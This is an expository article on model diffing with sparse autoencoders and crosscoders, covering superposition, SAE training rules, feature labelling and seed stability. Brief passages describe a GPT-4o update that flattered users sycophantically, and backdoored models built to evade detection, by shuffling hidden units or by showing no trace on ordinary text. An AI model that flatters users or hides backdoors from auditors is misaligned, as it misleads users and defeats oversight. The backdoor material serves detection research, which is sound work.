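# Sparse features as the unit for comparing language models

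## The problem of comparing two language models

Model diffing compares two neural networks, mostly by their internal workings, to find out how they differ. The networks here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies update these models often, and safety auditors need to know what each update changed. Model diffing is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network when it produces an answer. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that this gap may widen as models grow.

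### Inside a language model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer in the model's stack reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back. The layers contain two kinds of component: attention heads, which can also read the lists of earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which handle one token at a time. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel, since a component in layer 20 can read what a component in layer 3 added. After the last layer, a final step converts the last token's list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to choose the next token.

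An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. Gaperon, the test model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), uses Meta's Llama design and has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a text of a thousand tokens gives 32,000 activations of that size. Activations change with the text, but the weights, the numbers set in training that determine what each layer computes, stay the same. One can picture a Gaperon activation as an arrow in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and researchers mostly look for meaning in the directions of that space.

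A base model is trained only to continue text, using a very large collection of it. Fine-tuning then trains the same weights further for a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this is done for ChatGPT. The model is first trained on ideal responses written by humans or existing models, and then by reinforcement learning, in which it writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind more likely. A fine-tuned model and its base therefore have the same architecture and share much of their training, whereas two models from different companies may differ in the number of layers, the width of the residual stream and even how they split text into tokens.

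### Tests find what their authors looked for

Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, which are sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Anthropic's post *A “diff” tool for AI* (March 2026) points out that because people write these tests, the tests can only cover risks that somebody has already thought of and learned to measure.

Evaluations can miss a change in behaviour between two versions of a model, as they did with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update in late April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI reported that its evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the model beforehand seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt the behaviour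 was slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on deployment tracked sycophancy.

OpenAI already knew about this risk but had no test for it. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy for some time, and the company's written specification for its models discourages it. If anything, this makes the problem worse, because the tests did not cover even the risks the company knew about. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the paper that Anthropic's post summarises, suggest that a comparison with the previous version could have flagged the change in time. They offer this as a hypothetical, and their experiments are on other models.

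Backdoors are even harder to detect. Someone who plants a backdoor trains a model to misbehave whenever a particular trigger, such as a rare string of characters, appears in the prompt, and to act normally otherwise. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behaviour. Asking more of the usual questions would not help much.

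Programmers have a tool for a similar problem. A diff tool lists the lines that differ between the old and new versions of a large program, so that a reviewer can read only those. In Anthropic's illustration, the reviewer reads 50 changed lines instead of a million. The reviewer doesn't need to know beforehand what kind of mistake to look for, because the tool shows every place where a new mistake could be. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of doing the same for neural networks to a team at OpenAI in 2018. The hope was that auditors could review a model's safety by looking at how it had changed from one already in use.

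### What to compare

Diff tools compare programs line by line, but the right unit for comparing language models is much less clear, and researchers have tried several.

The most familiar way to compare two language models is by their benchmark scores. A benchmark is a public test given to many models, and its result is usually a single percentage, which doesn't show which questions a model got right. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, collected 1,707 published comparisons in which a compressed model and its original had answered the same questions. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of these comparisons, but in 128 of those 145 they got different questions right. In one of Singh's own experiments, two methods of compressing the same model produced scores 0.58 percentage points apart on a set of mathematics problems. Between one compressed version and the other,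 9.1% of the problems went from right to wrong and 8.5% went from wrong to right, so these changes mostly cancelled out in the scores.

Models with separate origins differ more. Yang and Wang (2026) found in *Benchmark Illusion* that models with comparable accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%. These figures include questions that both models got wrong with different answers, so they somewhat overstate how much the models differ in which questions they answer correctly. Comparing individual answers reveals some differences that total scores hide. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) goes further by using another language model to summarise how two models' written responses differ. But all of these methods can find a difference only if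 someone has asked a question that reveals it.

The weights have no such dependence. They are all there, whatever anyone asks, and one could simply subtract one model's from the other's. For models trained separately this fails, for a reason that Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) set out in *Git Re-Basin*. Suppose a layer computes

$$z_{\ell+1} = \sigma(W_\ell z_\ell + b_\ell),$$

where $z_\ell$ holds the layer's inputs, $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are its weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that acts on each number separately. Let $P$ be a matrix that shuffles the layer's units into another order. Replace $W_\ell$ with $PW_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ with $Pb_\ell$, and undo the shuffle in the next layer by replacing $W_{\ell+1}$ with $W_{\ell+1}P^\top$. Every weight in the two layers may now sit in a different place, and the network computes exactly what it did before. A small network with three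 layers of 512 units has about $10^{3498}$ such rearrangements, and which of them training arrives at is a matter of the random starting point. Ainsworth and colleagues give algorithms that bring two networks of the same design back into line, and Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, does so for several networks at once. Their purpose is to average the networks into one, though, and an alignment of this kind does not tell anyone what the remaining differences mean.

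Fine-tuning normally leaves a model's hidden units in the same positions, so subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's works rather well. *Watch the Weights* (2025) extracts from this difference a direction that separates prompts containing a backdoor's trigger from prompts without it. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated such differences into ranked lists of words, and in 11 of 12 settings a word naming the hidden behaviour was among the first ten. They also found that shuffling the hidden units, as described above, hides the backdoor from this method. Comparing activations withstood that attack but failed against another, in which the backdoored model had learned to show no trace of the backdoor on ordinary text. None of the methods they tried resisted both attacks.

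Single neurons are a smaller unit of comparison, but most neurons in one model have no counterpart in another. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP, and its counterpart is a neuron that responds to the same text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared every pair of neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Over 100 million tokens, only 1–5% of neurons had consistent counterparts, and those few usually had a clear interpretation. A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that the share grew during training and reached nearly 6%. Since so few neurons match even between models of the same design, neurons are a poor basis for comparing models that differ more.

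The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more things than it has neurons and so spreads most of them over several neurons. The individual numbers in the residual stream are no better as units of comparison. In theory they have no special meaning, because information can lie along any direction. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that this is not quite true in practice and tentatively attributes the discrepancy to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. A side effect of training like this is unlikely to make the individual numbers meaningful.

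Another approach is to run both models on the same $N$ texts, record all the activations at one layer of each as tables $R$ and $R'$, and compute a similarity score $m(R, R')$. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys many such measures. Each has to ignore differences that do not matter, such as the order of the neurons, and researchers disagree about how much to ignore. One good argument for ignoring every invertible linear transformation is that the next layer could always undo it. But when there are more dimensions than texts, a measure that does this treats all tables of full rank as equivalent. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that networks can also score higher merely because they are deeper or wider. After the scores were corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence between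 models disappeared, although inputs that were close neighbours in one model still tended to be close neighbours in another.

Even with a perfect similarity score, an auditor could learn that two models are 80% alike and have no idea what the other 20% consists of. A distance between two networks is enough for some tasks, such as detecting stolen models, an example Jiralerspong and Bricken mention. But an auditor who wants to know whether a new model has picked up a harmful tendency needs to know what the differences are.

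Features are an attempt to supply a unit for comparing models. A feature is one element of a learned dictionary, with a direction in activation space and a strength on each token. A sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network, learns the dictionary by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few such elements. Because a feature can span many neurons, superposition is less of an obstacle. A person can also read the passages on which a feature is strongest and guess at the concept it stands for, such as refusals or flattery. The feature itself is also a guess. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses, whereas neurons are coordinates that the architecture supplies.

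Steering is the usual way to test the hypothesis. While the model is writing, a researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, $h \leftarrow h + \alpha d$, where $h$ is the activation, $d$ the direction and $\alpha$ a chosen strength. A positive $\alpha$ amplifies the feature and a negative one suppresses it. The researcher then compares the output with what the model writes without steering. Anthropic gives the example of a feature that seems to be responsible for censorship. If suppressing it makes the answers consistently less censored, that is evidence that the feature helps cause the behaviour rather than only accompanying the topic. Steering too strongly can also make the text incoherent, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had a second model rate the coherence of steered answers as well as their content.

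### Where the software analogy fails

Unlike the lines of a program, features don't exist until a researcher trains a dictionary, which means choosing its size, the texts it learns from and the way it enforces sparsity. Two people who train dictionaries on the same two models may get different lists of features, even with identical settings, because the training starts from random numbers. A diff tool run twice on the same two files gives the same list. When Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated their own comparison, they recovered one of their main findings every time and others only in some of the runs.

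A software diff is also complete, since applying the listed changes to the old file reproduces the new file exactly. A dictionary only approximates the activations, so the list will omit any difference that lies in the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that each step, from neurons to features and then to features that span two models, avoids some awkward details of the network but moves further from the network itself.

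Comparing two models also requires deciding which features match. An unchanged line of code is identical in both versions, but a feature is rarely identical in two models, so someone must decide how similar is similar enough. This problem is fairly mild for a base model and its fine-tuned version. For models of different design, Anthropic's post compares the task to compiling a bilingual dictionary instead of using a change tracker, because a compiler can easily force a translation onto a word that has none. A method can likewise pair features that don't correspond, or make the opposite mistake and report a feature as new when both models had it all along.

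A model diff produces a long list of candidate differences. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model and found between four and five thousand features specific to each, most of which they could not readily interpret. *What we learned trying to diff base and chat models* reports thousands of features in a small Google model that seemed to belong only to the chat version, but most looked like noise. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend their method for screening, to be followed by further tests, because it misses little but raises many false alarms. In a post about their work for general readers, Anthropic cautions that a single diff can surface thousands of features, and "only a small fraction of these may correspond to meaningful behavioral risks".

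## How activations are decomposed into sparse features

Splitting an activation into features makes sense only if directions in activation space mean something. Researchers call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. On this view, a model represents a concept, such as legal language or an apology, by one fixed direction, and the further an activation extends along it, the more strongly the concept is present. Let $h$ be an activation and $d$ a vector of length 1 in that direction. The dot product $d^\top h$ then measures the strength, and adding a multiple of $d$ to $h$, as in steering, should make the output express the concept more. In the strong version of the hypothesis, the whole activation is a sum of such parts,

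$$h \approx \sum_i f_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ is its strength on this token.

The weak version, which covers only some concepts, has much better support. Barez and colleagues point out that simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts in the activations, and that steering along single directions often changes behaviour as expected. They also list representations that don't fit, including features spread over several interacting subspaces and algorithms that depend on non-linear transformations. They treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A dictionary of directions will probably miss or distort any representation that doesn't fit.

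### More features than dimensions

A residual stream of 4,096 numbers can have at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a model represents many more features than that by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which are plentiful in high-dimensional spaces. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For two random directions in $n$ dimensions, it is typically within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of zero, which is about 0.06 for 256 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096.

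*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), an early study from Anthropic, demonstrated the effect in a very small network. The input $x$ lists the strengths of $M$ artificial features, most of them zero. The network compresses this list into $n$ numbers, with $n$ smaller than $M$, and expands it again:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

The columns of the learned matrix $W$ are the features' directions, $b$ is a learned vector of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training brings $y$ as close to $x$ as possible. When the features were often active, the network gave the most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them than it had dimensions, which caused some interference between them. A follow-up, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), describes a middle regime in which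 the directions overlap but the network also drops some features.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to see how this works. Place their directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.866), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.866).$$

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then $h = (1, 0)$. Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, which leaves the correct strengths. If features 1 and 2 are both active with strength 1, then $h = (0.5, 0.866)$ and each is recovered as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and $h$ is zero. So superposition works only when few features are active at a time.

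Toy networks learn balanced arrangements like this triangle. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) reports that trained toy networks use nearly all their capacity, and proves that in this case their features fall into groups that form tight frames. A tight frame is a set of directions, such as the triangle's, spread evenly over the dimensions they occupy.

The example also shows why single neurons make poor units. If the two numbers in $h$ are two neurons, the first rises with feature 1 and falls with features 2 and 3, while the second rises with feature 2 and falls with feature 3, so neither stands for one feature. Researchers call neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts polysemantic, and language models have many of them. Their presence doesn't prove superposition, though. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough neurons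 for every feature.

Researchers still disagree about how bad neurons are as units of analysis. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that written descriptions fitted the features of sparse autoencoders much better than they fitted neurons, even when they counted only the most active neurons on each token. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes the opposite view. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many features of transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that imitates an MLP, are essentially neurons. The last two papers study MLPs, however, while Jiralerspong and Bricken compare residual streams, which have no neurons to use instead.

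### The sparse autoencoder step by step

If each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set, the task is to find that set from the activations alone. Neuroscientists and engineers studied this problem, called sparse coding, in the 1990s. Their methods usually solved a new optimisation problem for every input, which is too slow for language models. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns an encoder that computes the feature strengths directly.

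Researchers first choose a place in the model, often the residual stream after a middle layer, and record its activations on many millions of tokens. Each activation $h$ has $n$ numbers, and the dictionary has $M$ features, with $M$ much larger than $n$. The encoder computes one number for each feature:

$$a = W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}.$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix with $M$ rows, one for each feature, and $n$ columns. The offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ numbers and acts as a typical activation, so the encoder works on how $h$ differs from it. The offset $b_{\text{enc}}$ has $M$ numbers and makes individual features easier or harder to activate.

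A non-linearity then turns $a$ into the feature strengths $f$. In the original design it is the ReLU, so that $f_i = \max(0, a_i)$, and a feature is active if its strength is above zero. Finally, the decoder adds up the active features' directions:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i d_i.$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, and $d_i$, the decoder direction of feature $i$, is column $i$ of a matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce a loss with two terms,

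$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$. Neither term specifies which concepts the autoencoder should learn. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) therefore calls the dictionary's elements "latents", to distinguish what the autoencoder has learned from whatever features the language model itself uses.

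The triangle can serve as a dictionary with $n = 2$ and $M = 3$. Set both offsets to zero and use the three directions as the rows of the encoder as well. Now take the activation $h = (2, 0.3)$. The encoder gives

$$a = (2,\ -0.74,\ -1.26),$$

and the ReLU turns this into the sparse code $f = (2, 0, 0)$. The reconstruction is $\hat h = 2d_1 = (2, 0)$, the error is $(0, 0.3)$, and the squared error is 0.09. One active feature has captured nearly all of the activation and lost its second number altogether. The code $(2.17, 0.35, 0)$ would reproduce $h$ exactly, but it needs two features. Which of the two codes is better depends on how much weight sparsity gets.

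### L1, TopK and BatchTopK

Ideally the penalty would be the number of active features, or L0 norm. But this count stays the same when a feature's strength changes slightly, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, can't minimize it. The early SAEs for language models therefore used the loss above, whose penalty is the sum of the strengths, or L1 norm.

Besides limiting the number of active features, the L1 penalty weakens those that remain, a side effect known as shrinkage. In the example with $\lambda = 0.4$, the code $(2, 0, 0)$ has a squared error of 0.09 and a penalty of 0.80, for a total of 0.89. Lowering the first strength to 1.8 raises the error to 0.13 but cuts the penalty to 0.72, so the total falls to 0.85, the lowest possible value with this dictionary. The exact code with two features has a total of 1.01. In general, when only one feature is active, the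 penalty reduces its strength by $\lambda/2$. When the autoencoder covers two models, L1 can also produce false differences between them.

Dividing every strength by ten and multiplying every decoder direction by ten cuts the L1 penalty by 90%, but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active features unchanged. To prevent this, SAEs with an L1 penalty usually keep every decoder direction at length 1.

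*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK instead of the penalty, keeping the $k$ largest entries of $a$ for each token and setting the others to zero. With $k = 1$, the example gives $(2, 0, 0)$, so the active feature keeps its full value. Researchers can choose the number of active features directly instead of repeating training runs to find a suitable $\lambda$. However, every token gets the same number, whether it is the first word of a document or the key point of an argument.

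*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. In a batch of $B$ tokens, it keeps the $B \times k$ largest entries, wherever they are. Suppose $k = 2$ and a batch has two tokens, one with entries 5, 0.4 and 0.3 and the other with 4, 3 and 2. TopK keeps 5 and 0.4 for the first token and 4 and 3 for the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest overall, so the first token gets one feature and the second gets three. In the paper's experiments, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. The tokens with the fewest were mostly the marker at the start of each text, whose activation contains little information.

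With a shared budget, a token's features depend on which other tokens are in its batch. To avoid this, Bussmann and colleagues replace the budget after training with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest strength kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this method. In the 2024 experiments, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK on both models tested, GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 2B. The experiments on Gemma also included JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves strengths above it unchanged. BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than JumpReLU at every sparsity setting, but it preserved the model's predictions better only at the sparsest one.

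According to Barez and colleagues, the L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline. Recent dictionaries use one of the newer rules:

| Source | Language models | Rule | Active features per token | Features in a dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters | JumpReLU | target of 10 to 150 | about 16,000 to 1 million |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK | 50 or 100 | about 32,000 to 128,000 |
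| Jiralerspong and Bricken | Two pairs of models | BatchTopK | 200 on average | 131,072 |

Alibaba's Qwen team released *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of dictionaries for its own models that, like Google's, covers every layer. In 2024, Gao and colleagues had already trained an SAE on GPT-4 with 16 million features, more than either collection has. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their dictionary on a middle layer of each model, using 100 million pairs of activations. They lowered the limit on active features per token from 1,000 to 200 over the first 5,000 of 100,000 training steps, so that features could form before the full constraint applied.

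### Dead features

Large dictionaries tend to contain many features that are never active. Jiralerspong and Bricken, like Gao and colleagues, use the usual test and count a feature as dead if it has been inactive for 10 million tokens in a row. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in Gao and colleagues' experiments died. Gao and colleagues also mention that only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive in an SAE that Anthropic trained in 2024.

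A dead feature rarely recovers by itself. Since its strength is zero, it contributes nothing to the reconstruction, and the reconstruction loss gives no signal about how to improve it. Gao and colleagues used two remedies. They start training with the encoder's rows equal to the decoder's directions, as in the triangle example, and they add an auxiliary loss that gives dead features a job of their own. It works on the leftover error:

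1. Reconstruct the activation with the living features and compute the error $e = h - \hat h$.
2. Among the dead features, pick those that respond most strongly to the error, usually 512 of them.
3. Use only these to build a reconstruction $\hat e$ of the error.
4. Add $\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$ to the main loss, with a small weight, usually 1/32.

Dead features therefore shift towards representing what the active features miss, until some become useful enough to activate normally. With both remedies, only 7% of the 16 million features for GPT-4 were dead. Jiralerspong and Bricken report 5.0% and 5.6% for two dictionaries trained on the same pair of models, and *Qwen-Scope* describes its share of dead features as negligible.

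Some features that look dead are only rarely active. Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and 15% of the features were never active. On a collection closer to the dictionary's training text, 1% were never active. Anyone who compares two models on texts that don't activate certain features will therefore overlook them, even if both models and their dictionaries have learned them.

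### How a feature gets a name

Newly trained features have no names, and 131,072 of them are too many for people to read the passages for each one, so a language model writes the descriptions. Jiralerspong and Bricken's pipeline, which builds on software by Paulo and colleagues, does this in two stages.

For each feature, the pipeline collects the ten passages on which it is strongest and marks the tokens responsible. Claude Opus 4.1 reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. Claude then receives the description and 20 passages, ten on which the feature is strongest and ten chosen at random, and picks out those that match the description. The detection score is the share of passages it classifies correctly. Guessing would give about 0.5, and Jiralerspong and Bricken count a feature as interpretable if it scores at least 0.8. The average score was about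 0.88. Each of their experiments took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude.

This test is fairly easy because it checks the label against the same kind of passage that produced it. Features are also active at weaker strengths, often on different material. Paulo and colleagues used a harder version, with 100 passages taken evenly from the whole range of strengths and 100 on which the feature was inactive. Labels written from the strongest examples worked well for ruling out inactive passages but missed many where the feature was only weakly active. Labels written from the whole range covered more of those passages but were sometimes too broad to be informative. The detection score had a correlation of 0.59 with people's ratings of how well labels fitted individual passages, which is decent agreement but leaves much room for error.

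A label can also be too broad without lowering its score. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" scored well on an earlier automatic test, although the feature was inactive on most uses of the word. Ten random passages are unlikely to reveal this problem, since few of them will contain "stop".

A label built from examples describes the text on which a feature is active but leaves out how the feature affects what the model writes next. This is a more serious gap if the aim is to find differences in behaviour. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words to do with reputation. The texts on which it was active had no simple pattern, and its detection score was 0.6. Under the 0.8 rule it would count as uninterpretable, even though its effect is easy to describe. Across many features,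 they found that those with poor example-based labels tended to be slightly easier to explain by their effects.

Feature labels can also fail to hold across languages. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) selected features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and whose labels described the content. On the same sentence in Serbian, these features were inactive up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. Serbian has two alphabets with an exact conversion between them, and the features were inactive on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one. The labels don't indicate these differences. In a comparison of an American model with a Chinese one, a label that holds in English may not hold in Chinese, so it would be worth checking before drawing conclusions from it.

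### The part that stays unexplained

The standard measure of how well a dictionary reproduces the activations is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \hat h_t \rVert^2}{\sum_t \lVert h_t - \bar h \rVert^2},$$

where $h_t$ is the activation on token $t$, $\hat h_t$ is its reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and one that always returned the average would score 0. Jiralerspong and Bricken report 0.817. This is a normal figure for current dictionaries: Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, trained a separate SAE for each of four models with about a billion parameters and got between 0.807 and 0.868. Even a good dictionary, then, leaves out almost a fifth of the variance.

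A higher score is not always better. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with one active feature per token, by having an entry for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would score perfectly but be useless. The score also measures size, which is a poor guide to importance. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's real activations with reconstructions from their largest SAE, its predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares this damage with the damage from setting the activations to zero.

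A comparison misses any difference in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't explain, so finding no candidate difference is only weak evidence that two models are alike in some respect. Rare behaviours are the most worrying case, because a direction that matters on one token in a million adds almost nothing to the total variance, and a dictionary can leave it out without visibly lowering its score. McDougall and colleagues address part of the problem by training some of their dictionaries a little further with an extra loss term that penalises changes in the model's predictions. This favours features that affect the output, but only on the texts used for training.

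A dictionary that covers several models may describe some better than others. As a baseline, Ognev and colleagues trained a crosscoder, an SAE that learns from several models at once, on all four of their models. It explained 68% to 69% of the variance in three of them and 23% in the fourth, Gemma 3. The average of 57% doesn't show this gap. Jiralerspong and Bricken report a single figure for their pair of models, which doesn't reveal whether the dictionary describes both equally well.

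They also excluded from the training loss any activation more than twice as long as the median in its batch. This mostly affected Qwen, whose activations on the first token of a text can be ten times as long as the median. *Qwen-Scope* filters out such extremes too, because they make training unstable. The precaution is sensible, but it means the dictionary isn't trained to represent differences between the models that lie in those activations.

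## Whether a feature is a stable unit

A unit of comparison should not depend on who measures it. If two researchers train SAEs on the same model, with the same settings and texts, their dictionaries should contain roughly the same features. If they don't, a comparison of two different models will also pick up differences between the dictionaries, with no easy way to separate these from real differences between the models. The simplest check is therefore to train two SAEs on a single model and compare their features.

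### Same data, different seed

An SAE's random initial weights depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the output of the same MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

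Features have no natural order, so feature 12 in one dictionary has no special relation to feature 12 in the other. Paulo and Belrose paired them with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each feature in one dictionary exactly one partner in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. They ran it once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They counted a feature as recurring if it got the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of the features met this standard.

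The similarities fell into two clusters. Some features had a close counterpart in the other dictionary, while others, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, had a mostly unrelated partner. Orphans had lower detection scores on average, but many were easy to interpret. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its partner, with a similarity of only 0.10, was active on short fragments inside longer words. So a feature can pass Jiralerspong and Bricken's test for interpretability, a score of at least 0.8, and still be missing from another dictionary of the same model.

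When two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each were compared on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the features recurred. An auditor who thought the dictionaries came from two different models would find about 92,000 features in each that seemed missing from the other.

Training more SAEs only slowly reduces the share of features without a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose trained nine on the Pythia activations, and about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

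Small dictionaries are much more stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* repeats the seed test at three sizes, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* does so for a dictionary of only 15 features, built to classify the steps in a model's reasoning:

| Source | Activations from | Features in the dictionary | Features with a match in another run |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) | ORZ-7B | 15 | 93.3% |
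| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) | Gemini | 512 | 91.8% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* | Gemini | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The matching rules differ somewhat, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement rose with longer training and fell as they allowed more active features per token. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary is large and allows many active features, but it is a crosscoder, and these figures come from ordinary SAEs.

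Reconstruction scores don't show whether features are stable across seeds, because two dictionaries can reconstruct activations equally well with different features. When Ognev and colleagues trained their own multi-model dictionary from three seeds, the fraction of variance explained differed by at most 0.003 for each model, but the features could still have differed. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting stability across seeds alongside the reconstruction loss for this reason.

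### The argument against canonical units

Better training methods might remove seed dependence, but Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give a deeper reason to doubt that features are stable units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Their experiments test completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

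To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching. If the reconstruction improves, the added feature carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the two SAEs overlap and the stitched SAE counts the same information twice. In that case, the new feature can replace the related features in the smaller SAE instead of being added to them. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they treated a feature as new if its cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7.

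By this rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one SAE were new compared with an SAE half its size. One of the new features was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest features in the smaller SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also reconstructed activations worse where this feature was active. So an SAE can lack a feature even when the model represents the corresponding information.

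To test whether features are atomic, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, expressing each feature as a sum of a few simpler ones. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each of the original 49,152. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave out much of the information in the original features.

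The sparsity requirement explains why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represent a blue square with two. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, and represent it with one. The larger dictionary is sparser, but its features are less basic. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size is right for every purpose, and advise researchers to try several and choose the one that suits the task.

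### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found an example in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. It had one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that start with a capital "L", instead of a single feature for both.

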